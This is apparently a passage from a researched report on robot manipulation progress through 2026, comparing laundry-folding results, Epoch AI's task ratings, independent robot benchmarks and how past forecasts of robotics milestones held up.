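*SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022) replaced the search for corners with a neural network. The network used an overhead image of a crumpled garment to choose a movement for two grippers, such as grasping two points and flinging the cloth flat. After training on 4,300 example movements, the system folded garments in under two minutes on average, with a 93% success rate. It also worked on garments of new colours, shapes and stiffness. A person still had to specify where the folds should go.

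The later figures come from companies. Rivière and Denain (2026) collected those of Physical Intelligence and the California company DYNA Robotics in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organization Epoch AI. The last row comes from *GEN-1*, Generalist's announcement of its April 2026 model.

| Reported | System | Items | Success | Time per item | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
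| 2010 | Berkeley's PR2 | Towels | 50 of 50 | 25 min | None |
| 2022 | SpeedFolding | T-shirts and other garments | 93% | Under 2 min | Choosing the fold lines |
| By February 2026 | Physical Intelligence | T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Not given | Not given |
| By February 2026 | Physical Intelligence | Harder items, such as jeans | 75% | At least 10 times a person's, for jeans | Buttoning shirts beforehand |
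| By February 2026 | DYNA-1 | Napkins | 99.4% of about 850 | 1 min 42 s | None in 24 hours |
| By February 2026 | DYNA-1i | Shirts of various fabrics and sizes | Not given | 1 min 30 s | Not given |
| April 2026 | GEN-1 | T-shirts | 86 in a row | Not given | None |

Most of the gain in folding speed came before today's robot foundation models. The time per item fell by a factor of about twelve between 2010 and 2022, though the 2010 figure is for towels and the 2022 figure is for T-shirts. SpeedFolding, the 2022 system, already folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, and DYNA-1i folds roughly 40 shirts an hour.

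The times are only loosely comparable. The two DYNA values in the table are averages calculated from total output, so they include any pauses. Rivière and Denain put DYNA-1 at roughly 60% of human speed. At 102 seconds per napkin, that would mean a person needs about a minute for each one. This seems slow even for an elaborate fold, so the 60% probably doesn't describe the average over the whole day.

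The success rates are also defined differently. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and the company's reported 99% success rate is the share of towels that passed a quality check. Generalist counts T-shirts folded "without intervention", so a shirt still counts if the robot fumbles a sleeve and tries again.

After 2022, robots improved mainly in where and for how long they could work. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. DYNA's robot has folded clothes in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall. According to *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a 2025 essay on a robotics blog, the company's founder gave a conference talk while the robot folded T-shirts beside him, in a setting that was not in its training data. A live demonstration is better evidence than an edited film,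 although it gives little information about the success rate.

Household laundry also includes clothes that are not ready to fold. Physical Intelligence's robot takes about twenty times as long as a person to handle an inside-out T-shirt. By February 2026, no company had a robot folding the full range of ordinary clothes for customers.

### Epoch AI's ratings of eleven tasks

Laundry is one of 14 tasks that Rivière and Denain rated. They took whichever robot did a task best, humanoid or not, and left out machines that follow a script or have a remote operator. For each task they looked at reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and whether the robot had coped with new objects and places. They then assigned one of five levels:

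1. **Early research stage:** robots have done only fragments of the task.
2. **Significant limits in lab:** individual skills work, but under severe constraints.
3. **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of the task in controlled conditions, with reasonable reliability.
4. **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task for real, in a limited area or role.
5. **Production deployment:** commercial robots do the task safely and well enough to pay for themselves.

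The table gives the ratings for the industrial and household tasks. The other three tasks involved moving around, and all reached level 4 or 5.

| Task | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | 5 | Robots do this in real warehouses |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | 3 | Figure's humanoid was about 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
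| Connect cables inside a PC case | 2 | Robots have plugged in cables only where the sockets were easy to reach |
| Insert small objects, such as keys | 2 | Slow, often unreliable, and not shown with new objects |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | 1 | A robot positioned planks while a person did the screwing |
| Fold basic laundry | 3 | Reliable on simple items, with some success in new places |
| Tidy a bedroom | 3 | π0.5 did this in new homes, though often not at the first try |
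| Clean a kitchen | 2 | No robot did the dishes, the putting away and the wiping |
| Take out the rubbish | 2 | No robot lifted the bag out of its bin or tied it |
| Water plants | 2 | Robots spilled water and poured it on leaves |
| Cook simple meals | 1 | Robots did single steps, with ingredients that people had prepared |

Robots were in regular commercial use for only one of these eleven tasks. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm rather than a humanoid, moves items as different as books and bags of sweets in and out of storage, and calls a person when it can't handle something. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Although the objects vary a great deal, the arm's surroundings stay the same, and the warehouse operator can arrange them to suit the robot.

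Cable insertion shows how much the rating depends on the exact task. One research robot plugged in four types of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoids that attach flexible cables to battery packs. The rated task stayed at level 2 because it involves reaching into a cramped computer case, which neither robot had to do.

The ratings are judgements based largely on what companies chose to show. They also depend on how demanding each task's definition is. To pass at cooking, a robot must learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, while the plant-watering task has no such requirement. Rivière and Denain acknowledge that this makes the cooking standard harder to meet.

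Results from the following nine months weaken the reasons for three ratings but don't clearly move any task up a level. Laundry is probably the closest to moving up. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in one run, and T-shirts are a common household garment, but level 4 would require a robot to fold varied clothes for customers.

For small objects, Generalist says that GEN-1 fits a phone into a case in 15.5 seconds and succeeds 99% of the time, so robots are no longer slow and unreliable at every such job. The rating also requires success with new objects, which Generalist doesn't claim here. Outside evidence also points the other way. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten robot policies on plugging in a charger, and none succeeded in any of its ten attempts.

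Rivière and Denain also rated cooking lower because no robot had learned recipes from a few demonstrations. GEN-1.5 has since learned short tasks from a single demonstration, but making a pasta dish takes far longer.

### Tests by people other than the developer

In a demo video, the developer chooses the tasks, the objects and when to stop filming. Since 2025, several groups have set up tests that take at least some of these choices away from the developer.

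*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) spread the testing of robot policies over seven academic institutions that all used the same type of robot arm. Evaluators chose any task they liked and ran two policies on it, one after the other, without knowing which was which. More than 600 such comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies. The ranking shows which policies are better than others, but even the top policy may perform poorly. The test also relies on volunteers, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an article on the same robotics blog, reports that some teams that offered to judge often failed to finish their assigned comparisons. A team that could choose which results to submit could push a policy up the ranking.

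*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measures success rates on physical robots, using a set of tabletop tasks called Table30. Its creators worked at the robotics company Dexmal and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In February 2026, Dexmal's own DM0 led with 37.3%, ahead of π0.5 with 17.7% and π0 with 9%, according to *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge* on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results.

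In RoboDojo, however, DM0 failed all 180 attempts on physical robots. Chen and colleagues had trained it themselves on their own tasks, so the result may partly reflect how well they set it up. DM0's leading score of 37.3% came from a test that its own developer had helped to create. Neither figure alone is a reliable measure of how good DM0 is.

RoboDojo has 18 physical tasks on three types of two-armed robot, including hanging up mugs, taking apart LEGO and putting the cap on a pen. Chen and colleagues kept the cameras and lighting fixed, and evaluators used an overlay of the correct starting layout on the live image to put every object back in the same place. As of July 2026, the best of ten policies, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its attempts, while people teleoperating the same robots succeeded every time.

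That 100% shows that the arms, grippers and cameras were good enough for every task, so the shortfall lay in the policies. That isn't true of every robot. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* describes a journalist's visit to 1X's home humanoid, NEO, which spent five minutes trying to load three items into a dishwasher. A person was controlling NEO at the time, so its policy can't have slowed it down.

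In RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, the best of 30 policies succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 76% for expert operators. On the tasks meant to test generalization, π0.5's score fell from 20.9 out of 100 in the standard scene to 5.8 when the software varied the background, lighting and clutter.

These tests also show how much one developer's models improved. Physical Intelligence announced π0 in October 2024 and π0.5 about six months later:

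| Test | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboChallenge, physical robots | 9% | 17.7% |
| RoboDojo, physical robots | 1.7% | 12.8% |
| RoboDojo, simulation | 1.5% | 6.9% |

In half a year, the success rate roughly doubled on one test and rose more than sevenfold on another. Both models still failed most tasks.

### The same model at 13% and at 94%

The largest physical test, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came in the autumn of 2026. Full-time operators ran robots at 124 sites in Asia, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. In 41 days they compared policies on 5,699 tasks that they made up using whatever was at hand. As in RoboArena, the operators didn't know which policies they were judging.

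When every task is different, a policy can look good because it happened to get easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimated an ability $\theta$ for each policy and a difficulty $\beta$ for each task together, using the formula

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A policy whose ability equals the difficulty of the task has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is two units lower, the chance is 12%. Failing an easy task therefore lowers a policy's ranking much more than failing one that nearly every policy fails.

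None of the eight policies, five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose models, had trained on these particular tasks. None got above 13% in any of six categories, such as stacking, opening things or using tools. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

When a general-purpose model and a specialist vision-language-action model tried the same task, the general-purpose model got further in 394 cases, the specialist got further in 265, and they tied in 242. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead of the specialists by 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points of task progress, while Grok 4.7 was 7.5 points behind. A year earlier, a general-purpose model would have had no chance in such a comparison, but both kinds of model still usually failed the tasks.

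In the other half of the experiment, the vision-language-action models could practise. Each received 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded on the same robot at the same site, and then made 25 attempts. These are the average success rates over five tasks per robot:

| Robot | Best model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% |
| Franka, a research arm | π0.5 | 84.0% |
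| YAM, a pair of arms | π0.5 | 93.6% |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | None | 0% |

The gap between 13% and 94% is the clearest measurement so far of how much practice on a specific task helps. The comparison is imperfect because the five practised tasks were probably easier on average than those the operators invented. The humanoid also practised but still scored 0%. It had to walk as well as handle objects, and even the best policy met only 23.2% of the intermediate goals.

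The same model's results also varied between robots. GR00T N1.7 was the best model on the cheap arm but scored only 42.4% on the Franka. On the pair of arms, evaluators stopped its attempts at a microwave task after nine trials for safety reasons.

π0.5 had trained for the tasks in RoboDojo as well, yet it succeeded there only 12.8% of the time. Most of this difference seems to come from the choice of tasks. Two of them were nearly the same in both tests. At stacking bowls, π0.5 succeeded in 60% of attempts in RoboDojo and 92% in RoboColosseum, and at standing bottles upright in 50% and 80%. The remaining RoboDojo tasks were mostly much harder, and a success rate quoted without its list of tasks is therefore close to meaningless.

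RoboColosseum is not wholly independent of MolmoAct2, which did best among the five specialist models on the unpractised tasks. Haoquan Fang, one of RoboColosseum's authors, also appears to be MolmoAct2's lead author, and two of the robots' general training sets came from the MolmoAct2 project. The blind comparisons protect against biased judging but can't remove the advantage of familiar data.

### Whole chores in simulation

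The BEHAVIOR Challenge, which Stanford researchers organize, tests longer tasks. A simulated two-armed robot on wheels has to complete whole household chores, each of which took people several minutes to demonstrate by teleoperation. An attempt counts as a full success only if every part of the goal is met at the end.

Robot Learning Collective, the team that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, fully succeeded in 12.4% of attempts on the hidden test, according to the competition's *Challenge Leaderboard*. In 2026 the second-placed team reached 41.2%, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

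| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chores | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes and other sites | 3 | 7 |
| Time limit | 2 × the average human time | 1.5 × the average human time |
| Full success | 12.4% (winner) | 41.2% (second place) |

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), another entrant's report, confirms that all 50 chores from 2025 were included again. The time limit was shorter, which should have lowered the score. The 50 new chores may have been easier or harder than the old ones, so the threefold rise is only an approximate measure of progress. Still, the change of chores alone seems unlikely to explain the rise.

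According to Robot Learning Collective's account of the contest, the 2025 entries had failed at long chores because the demonstrations contained no recoveries from mistakes and because many moments look alike. A robot in front of a closed fridge may be about to put the milk away or may have just done so, and it can't tell which from one camera image. The team dealt with this ambiguity by giving its policy two earlier images as well as the current one, and by training a separate network to estimate how far the chore had progressed.

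A widely repeated statistic is that robots fail at 88% of household tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) took the figure from Stanford's annual AI Index. It almost exactly matches the 2025 BEHAVIOR result. If it came from that result, it describes a simulated robot on wheels and was out of date within months.

Simulation also makes some chores easier than they are in real life. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that its system, one of the 2026 entrants, cooked a brisket in 7 of 10 attempts but never managed to clean a patio. The simulator treats meat as cooked once it has been hot enough, so the system doesn't have to judge whether it is done. These results don't contradict Epoch AI's low rating for cooking, because that rating concerns physical robots.

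### What GEN-1's 99% covers

A 99% success rate looks out of place beside all these figures. Generalist claims it for GEN-1 on "simple physical tasks", and gives averages of 64% for its previous model, GEN-0, and 19% for a version without broad training. Those averages match exactly three tasks for which the company published individual results:

| Task | No broad training | GEN-0 (November 2025) | GEN-1 (April 2026) |
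|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The 99% figure therefore seems to cover three jobs, and the robot had practised each with about an hour of robot data. The robot acted without an operator. Generalist says that not every task it tried reached this level, and it makes no claim about new rooms or new kinds of object.

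The table still shows striking progress on fixed tasks. If the company's own tests are accurate, the average failure rate fell from 36% to about 1% in five months. RoboDojo and RoboColosseum did not include GEN-1, so there is no outside figure to compare directly with its results. The closest is π0.5's 84% to 94% in RoboColosseum, because π0.5 had also practised its tasks. The 13% measures success without practice, so the same robot could score that low on unpractised tasks and much higher on practised ones.

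Generalist's long recordings provide a partial check. A robot with a 99% success rate would pack 100 phones in a row without a failure about 37% of the time, so the recorded run of more than 100 is believable. The run of 1,800 packed blocks implies a success rate of at least about 99.8%. The run of 86 T-shirts is weaker evidence, because a robot with a 97% success rate would get that far in about one run in 14, and a company can film several runs and publish the longest.

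The blog essay describing DYNA's live demonstration gives a rule for films like these: "The robot can do what you see it do, and literally nothing else."

### Why 99% may not be enough

Folding one box takes less than 15 seconds, but cleaning a kitchen involves dozens of separate actions, and failures accumulate over them as they did over RT-1's instructions. If a chore has $n$ independent steps that each succeed with probability $p$, the whole chore succeeds with probability $p^n$. The middle column below shows this probability for 20 steps. The last column shows it for a robot that notices each failure and can retry that step once, which raises each step's chance of success to $1-(1-p)^2$.

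| Success per step | All 20 steps, no second tries | All 20 steps, one second try each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

If a robot tidied the kitchen every evening and got each step right 99% of the time, it would still make a mistake more than once a week. At 95%, it would make a mistake on most evenings.

The same arithmetic explains how steady improvement in single movements can barely change results on whole chores for years and then raise them quite suddenly. If a typical BEHAVIOR chore has 20 steps, finishing 12.4% of chores, as in 2025, takes a success rate of about 90% per step, and finishing 41.2%, as in 2026, takes about 96%. Reducing the failures per step by a little over half would then be enough to more than triple the number of finished chores.

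Real failures are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Some chores have one step that the robot always fails, so it fails the chore however well it does the other nineteen. In RoboColosseum's laptop task, π0.5 got the lid almost closed in all 25 attempts but fully closed it in only 17. A sloppy step can also spoil the next one, as when a robot puts a cup down where its gripper can't reach the handle.

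Second tries help far more than a modest gain in accuracy. A robot that succeeds at 90% of steps and can retry each failed step once finishes as many chores as one that succeeds at 99% without retries. This is why it matters that GEN-1 can put a badly held washer down and pick it up again, and that Physical Intelligence trains its policies on recoveries from mistakes. But retrying only works if the robot notices the failure and can reverse it, which is possible with a dropped sock but not with a dropped glass or an overcooked egg. In many cooking steps, even a few minutes' delay ruins the result.

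## Was progress faster than people had forecast?

Progress was faster than forecast for running and for household tasks that a robot had to complete only once on film. It was slower than forecast for work that had to match a person's speed, such as folding clothes in a shop. The evidence for both claims is thin because few people have published robotics forecasts with a date and a criterion that others could check.

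The table compares some forecasts that can be checked with what had happened by early October 2026. The forecasts for 2022, 2024 and 2028 come from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. The roboticists Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Benjie Holson made most of the others. Holson, who used to work at Google X and is now at OpenAI, published his in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a September 2025 blog post. Elon Musk's forecasts are about Optimus, the humanoid that his car company Tesla is developing. Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events.

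| Who and when | Criterion | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1999 | One mobile robot does simple chores such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish | 2010 | Late, not yet met |
| Researchers, 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | Early 2022 | Late, not yet met |
| Researchers, 2016 | Assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, with non-specialized hardware | Late 2024 | Late, not yet met |
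| Researchers, 2016 | Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | Spring 2028 | Early (April 2026), judging by pace |
| Brooks, 2018 | Laboratory demonstration of a robot that gets around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Not before 2026 | Correct |
| Brooks, 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Unresolved |
| Metaculus, since 2020 | One AI system passes several tests, including assembling a detailed model car | Changes constantly | Unresolved |
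| Musk, 2021 | A prototype of Optimus | 2022 | On time |
| Musk, January 2025 | Several thousand Optimus robots built and doing useful things | End of 2025 | Late |
| Holson, September 2025 | Go through a push door with a round knob | December 2025 | Early (October 2025) |
| Holson, September 2025 | Hang up a men's dress shirt | 2028 to 2035 | Unresolved |
| Holson, as he recalled in 2026 | Complete 15 household tasks, once each on film | Early 2027 | Unresolved, but 12 done by January 2026 |

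### The 2016 survey

Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey had 32 milestones, but each person saw only a few of them. The median wait forecast was 5.6 years for laundry (30 respondents), 8.4 years for LEGO (35) and 11.8 years for the race (28). The dates in the table count these waits from the end of May 2016, the middle of the survey period. Each date is when the group put the chance of success at 50%, so even a group with perfect judgement would see about half of its milestones arrive late.

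The survey asked when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it wanted to (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). This definition makes it hard to prove that any milestone is late, since a laboratory might be able to achieve something it has never tried.

This makes little difference to the laundry forecast. Several well-funded companies have worked on folding for years, but none has published a result that matches a shop assistant in both speed and quality. DYNA's robot needs about a minute and a half per shirt, and Physical Intelligence's takes far longer than a person to handle an inside-out T-shirt. The predicted milestone is therefore more than four and a half years overdue.

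Much of that lateness comes from the requirement that a robot fold "as fast as" a shop assistant. If an assistant folds a T-shirt in 15 seconds and the survey had allowed a robot ten times as long, as Holson did in his challenges, the SpeedFolding system of 2022 would have met the standard within months of the forecast date. It took under two minutes and succeeded 93% of the time, although a person still had to choose the fold lines. The 30 answers can therefore look accurate or badly wrong, depending on how much speed matters.

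LEGO is a less certain case. The best result Grace and colleagues could cite in 2016 was a robot joining two large bricks. No robot has since been shown to assemble an arbitrary LEGO set, and in 2026 just taking LEGO apart was hard enough to be a test in RoboDojo. Furniture assembly, a similar job with bigger parts, got Epoch AI's lowest rating. But LEGO has attracted far less money than laundry, so a determined laboratory might do better than the public record suggests.

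The 5 km race went the other way. The autonomous robot that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 averaged a faster pace than the human 5 km record. No robot has raced the world's fastest runners over 5 km, so the criterion hasn't strictly been met. But the survey asked only whether this was feasible, and a robot that can keep up this pace for 21 km can presumably do so for five. The robot did fall near the finish, but by then it had already run four times the required distance.

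April 2026 is almost two years ahead of the forecast. The gap is larger under the definition of feasibility, which requires only that a top laboratory could do the task "in less than a year". If a company managed this in April 2026, the task was already feasible in about April 2025, when the best robot in the same race still needed 2 hours and 40 minutes. By that measure, the researchers were about three years too pessimistic.

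A well-calibrated group could easily see one milestone arrive by its forecast date and two miss theirs. If each of three milestones independently has a 50% chance of arriving by its date, there is a 50% chance that at most one will. The researchers' mistake about the order is more interesting. They expected robots to fold laundry six years before winning a race, but the race came first. Because some forecasts were too early and others too late, averaging the errors across all three would hide most of what the researchers got wrong.

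### How later surveys moved the dates

Zhang and colleagues repeated much of the survey in late 2019 and got usable forecasts from 296 researchers. They changed the question from when a milestone would be feasible to when somebody would achieve it and make it public. The forecast dates for 13 of the 18 repeated milestones, including the LEGO one, moved closer, even though this harder standard should have pushed them back.

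The largest changes were in forecasts for tasks that don't involve robots. The forecast date for winning a university mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier, and the date for writing a bestseller moved almost 25 years earlier. Language models had started to improve quickly by then, which probably made the researchers more optimistic about writing than about manual tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but it does show that forecasts were not all moving in the same direction, since the dates for particular milestones came closer.

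AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads, ran further surveys in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022, 738 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on the 2024 survey, sums up the respondents' view as "sooner than we thought".

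"Every task" includes folding shirts and building LEGO sets, so anyone who gives 2047 for all of them must also expect capable robot hands by then. That makes 2047 the latest date for the robotics tasks, but they could be expected at any time before then. The milestones that the 2023 survey highlighted as likely by 2028 were all software: building a payment website, imitating a popular musician's songs, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model. The big shift in forecasts in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that researchers had changed their minds about robots.

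### Holson's fifteen household tasks

In September 2025 Holson published a list of chores that he thought were just beyond what robots could do, with films of himself doing each one. He offered medals to the first team whose robot completed each task. The robot had to be general-purpose, work autonomously and move on wheels or legs, and the team's film had to run at normal speed without cuts. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. The table shows the tasks and who had completed them by January 2026.

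| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Round-knob push door (IHMC) | Self-closing push door with a lever handle (nobody) | Self-closing pull door with a lever handle (Physical Intelligence) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Hang up a dress shirt and fasten a button (nobody) |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Unlock a door with a key (Physical Intelligence, under easier conditions) |
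| Fingertips | Roll up a pair of socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-waste bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange by hand (nobody) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge (Physical Intelligence) | Wash peanut butter off its own gripper (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had expected robots to complete some bronze tasks in the first month or two, silver and gold ones over the following six months, and the hardest after a year to a year and a half. On that schedule, robots should have completed a handful of bronze tasks by late December, but they had completed all five and most of the silver and gold ones.

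His original post contains only two dates, and they give a more mixed picture. He expected a robot to get through the round-knob door by December, and IHMC, a research institute in Florida, sent him a film of one doing so in October. The dress shirt is still unclaimed, and he thought it was 3 to 10 years away, which doesn't fit the 18-month schedule he described later.

Most of the surprise came from one company, Physical Intelligence. On 22 December 2025, about three and a half months after the challenge, its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) presented films of its robots at work. The company had fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 separately for each task. People teleoperated the robots to record demonstrations, mostly under nine hours per task, and the robots then worked by themselves. According to Understanding AI, training a robot to turn a sock inside out took 176 successful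 examples, or about eight hours.

The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps. Nearly every task took them four to ten times as long as it would take a person. Holson's rules allowed this because a team needed to film only one successful attempt. A robot with a 52% success rate has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, so a prize for the first film measures whether a robot can do a task at all. Physical Intelligence says it could have raised the success rates with further training and had not treated this as a focused research project.

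Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same demonstrations, without the company's earlier robot training. This model never completed a task and got through 9% of the steps on average. The other model needed only a few hours of practice because it had already been trained extensively on handling objects. Holson had chosen the tasks, so the company couldn't pick ones that suited its robots, but the tests took place in its own laboratory and it reported its own results. The robots had practised the tasks they were tested on, and Holson told Scientific American that they might fail with a different sock, or on another table under different lighting.

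### Was it 10, 11 or "almost all"?

Physical Intelligence completed 10 of the 15 tasks, as Understanding AI reports. Scientific American's figure of 11 probably includes an orange that the robot peeled with a metal tool. Its gripper couldn't peel the orange without one, but Holson's rules didn't allow tools, and the company doesn't count this as a success.

Holson's phrase "almost all" fits better if it covers every team's results. Adding IHMC's door and Sunday Robotics' socks brings the total to 12 tasks, or 80%. A strict judge would count 11, because Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table. In the original task, somebody drops a bunch of keys into the robot's hand, and the robot has to find the right one and use it without putting the others down. In his January 2026 follow-up post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson gave the company credit for the key task but left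 the one-handed version open.

A robot may have completed one more task since. In April 2026 the Chinese humanoid maker Xingdong Era claimed that its robot had peeled an orange without tools, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). The company also claimed that its robot had turned a sock inside out with 32% fewer training examples. If Holson accepts the orange peeling, the total will rise to 13.

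### What Holson got wrong

Holson had reasoned carefully from the limits of the robots he knew. Their wrists gave no useful information about force, their fingers could do little more than open and close, and they had no sense of touch. From videos of them, he guessed that they were accurate to 1–3 cm. He chose tasks that he thought would require overcoming some of these limits. Turning a key, for example, seemed to require feeling how hard the key was pressing against the lock.

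Physical Intelligence overcame few of them. Its robots had simple grippers and relied on cameras instead of force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

He had therefore misjudged how hard the tasks were rather than how fast robots were improving, since robot hands had hardly changed between September and December. Perhaps a team could have done several of these tasks a year earlier if somebody had asked. His expectations held up for tasks that depended on the hand. He had written that the dress shirt would be hard partly because it would be hard to build a strong, dexterous hand small enough to fit inside a sleeve. Physical Intelligence likewise said it had not tried the task because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

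### The January 2026 tasks

Holson wrote in January that robots had completed nearly all his tasks about a year and three months earlier than he expected. He then set 15 harder ones, including catching a thrown egg, frying an egg and getting it onto a plate in one piece, hammering a nail flush with the wood, turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, and putting a cover on a duvet. Under the ten-times rule, a robot has 46 minutes to do the duvet task.

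More than seven months later, around the start of September 2026, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them, whereas teams had finished 12 of the original 15 in about four months. Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported in late August that humanoids had broken records in sprints but struggled to hammer nails.

Holson gave no dates this time and said he was less confident in his guesses than he used to be, so the new list can't show whether he was too optimistic or too pessimistic. It does count against the idea that robots could by now do any chore given a few hours of demonstrations. Several of the new tasks need quick reactions or real strength, which the first list mostly avoided. Companies may also have been silent because the first list was a novelty and solving part of the second would get them less attention.

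The first list did change Holson's longer-term forecast. He told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away.

### Brooks and Metaculus

Rodney Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018, partly in response to what he saw as exaggerated claims about robots and AI. For many, he gave a date before which the event would not happen, often with separate dates for a laboratory demonstration and a product. He said that before 2026 nobody would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. His earliest date for affordable products that could do this was 2035. He expected dexterous hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hoped to see them by 2040.

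None of these forecasts has proved too pessimistic so far. π0.5 came closest to contradicting the first when it tidied three unfamiliar homes in April 2025. But its robots were on wheels, so they couldn't climb steps, and three homes are too few to show that they could handle "just about any" home.

A "not before" date is a fairly safe forecast, though. It fails only if the event happens earlier, so a forecaster who wrote "not before 2100" beside everything would have been right for decades. Brooks took a real risk with the dates close to the present. He was right about 2026, when many people in the industry expected much more, but the dates that would test whether he was too cautious are still to come.

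Metaculus has the opposite difficulty, because its forecasts keep changing. Its best-known relevant question, open since 2020, asks when somebody will announce the first general AI system. The system must be able to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, pass a two-hour conversational test with expert judges, answer exam questions and write programs. The forecast date can therefore become earlier when language models improve, even if robots have not become better at assembly. The question is unresolved, and even its resolution would be a poor measure of progress in robotics.

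### Forecasts that came too early

Moravec, who explained why simple physical skills are hard for machines, was too optimistic about them. In a December 1999 article called *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that by 2010 there would be mobile robots the size of people, with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard, that could do simple chores such as dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish. Nobody can score the comparison with a lizard, but the chores are specific enough to check. Robots that only vacuumed were on sale well before 2010, but in 2026 Epoch AI still rated taking out the rubbish at level 2 of 5.

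Moravec had worked out the date from computing power. He estimated how much computation an animal's brain does, converted this into instructions per second, and extended the trend in computer speeds until the two met. He put a lizard's brain at a few billion instructions per second, which ordinary computers reached before 2010. He was right about computer speeds, but the robots he expected did not follow, because nobody yet had the software or the training data to make one that could handle a bin bag.

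Musk correctly predicted when Tesla would have a prototype of Optimus, but useful work took longer than he expected. In August 2021 he said that Tesla would probably have a prototype the following year, and in September 2022 one walked across a stage. In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla would build several thousand of the robots that year, and that he was confident they would be doing useful things by the end of it. A year later he told them that Optimus was still in the research phase and that Tesla's factories were not using it "in a material way".

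Tesla's public demonstrations had given a different impression. In October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks to guests at a Tesla event, and Musk told the audience that this was not a canned video. According to Understanding AI, people were fairly clearly controlling the robots remotely. The robots had the hardware to do a bartender's job but not the software. Anyone who thought they were acting autonomously would have found the forecast for 2025 reasonable.

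Makers of self-driving cars had made the same kind of mistake a decade earlier. In 2016 Ford said that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. Neither happened. Like Musk's forecast for 2025, these forecasts predicted a working product and came from companies with an interest in seeming close to one. Holson and the 2016 researchers were mostly forecasting that someone would show that a thing could be done. A demonstration can come earlier than forecast while the product based on it comes later, so forecasts about the same technology can be too pessimistic about one and too optimistic about the other.

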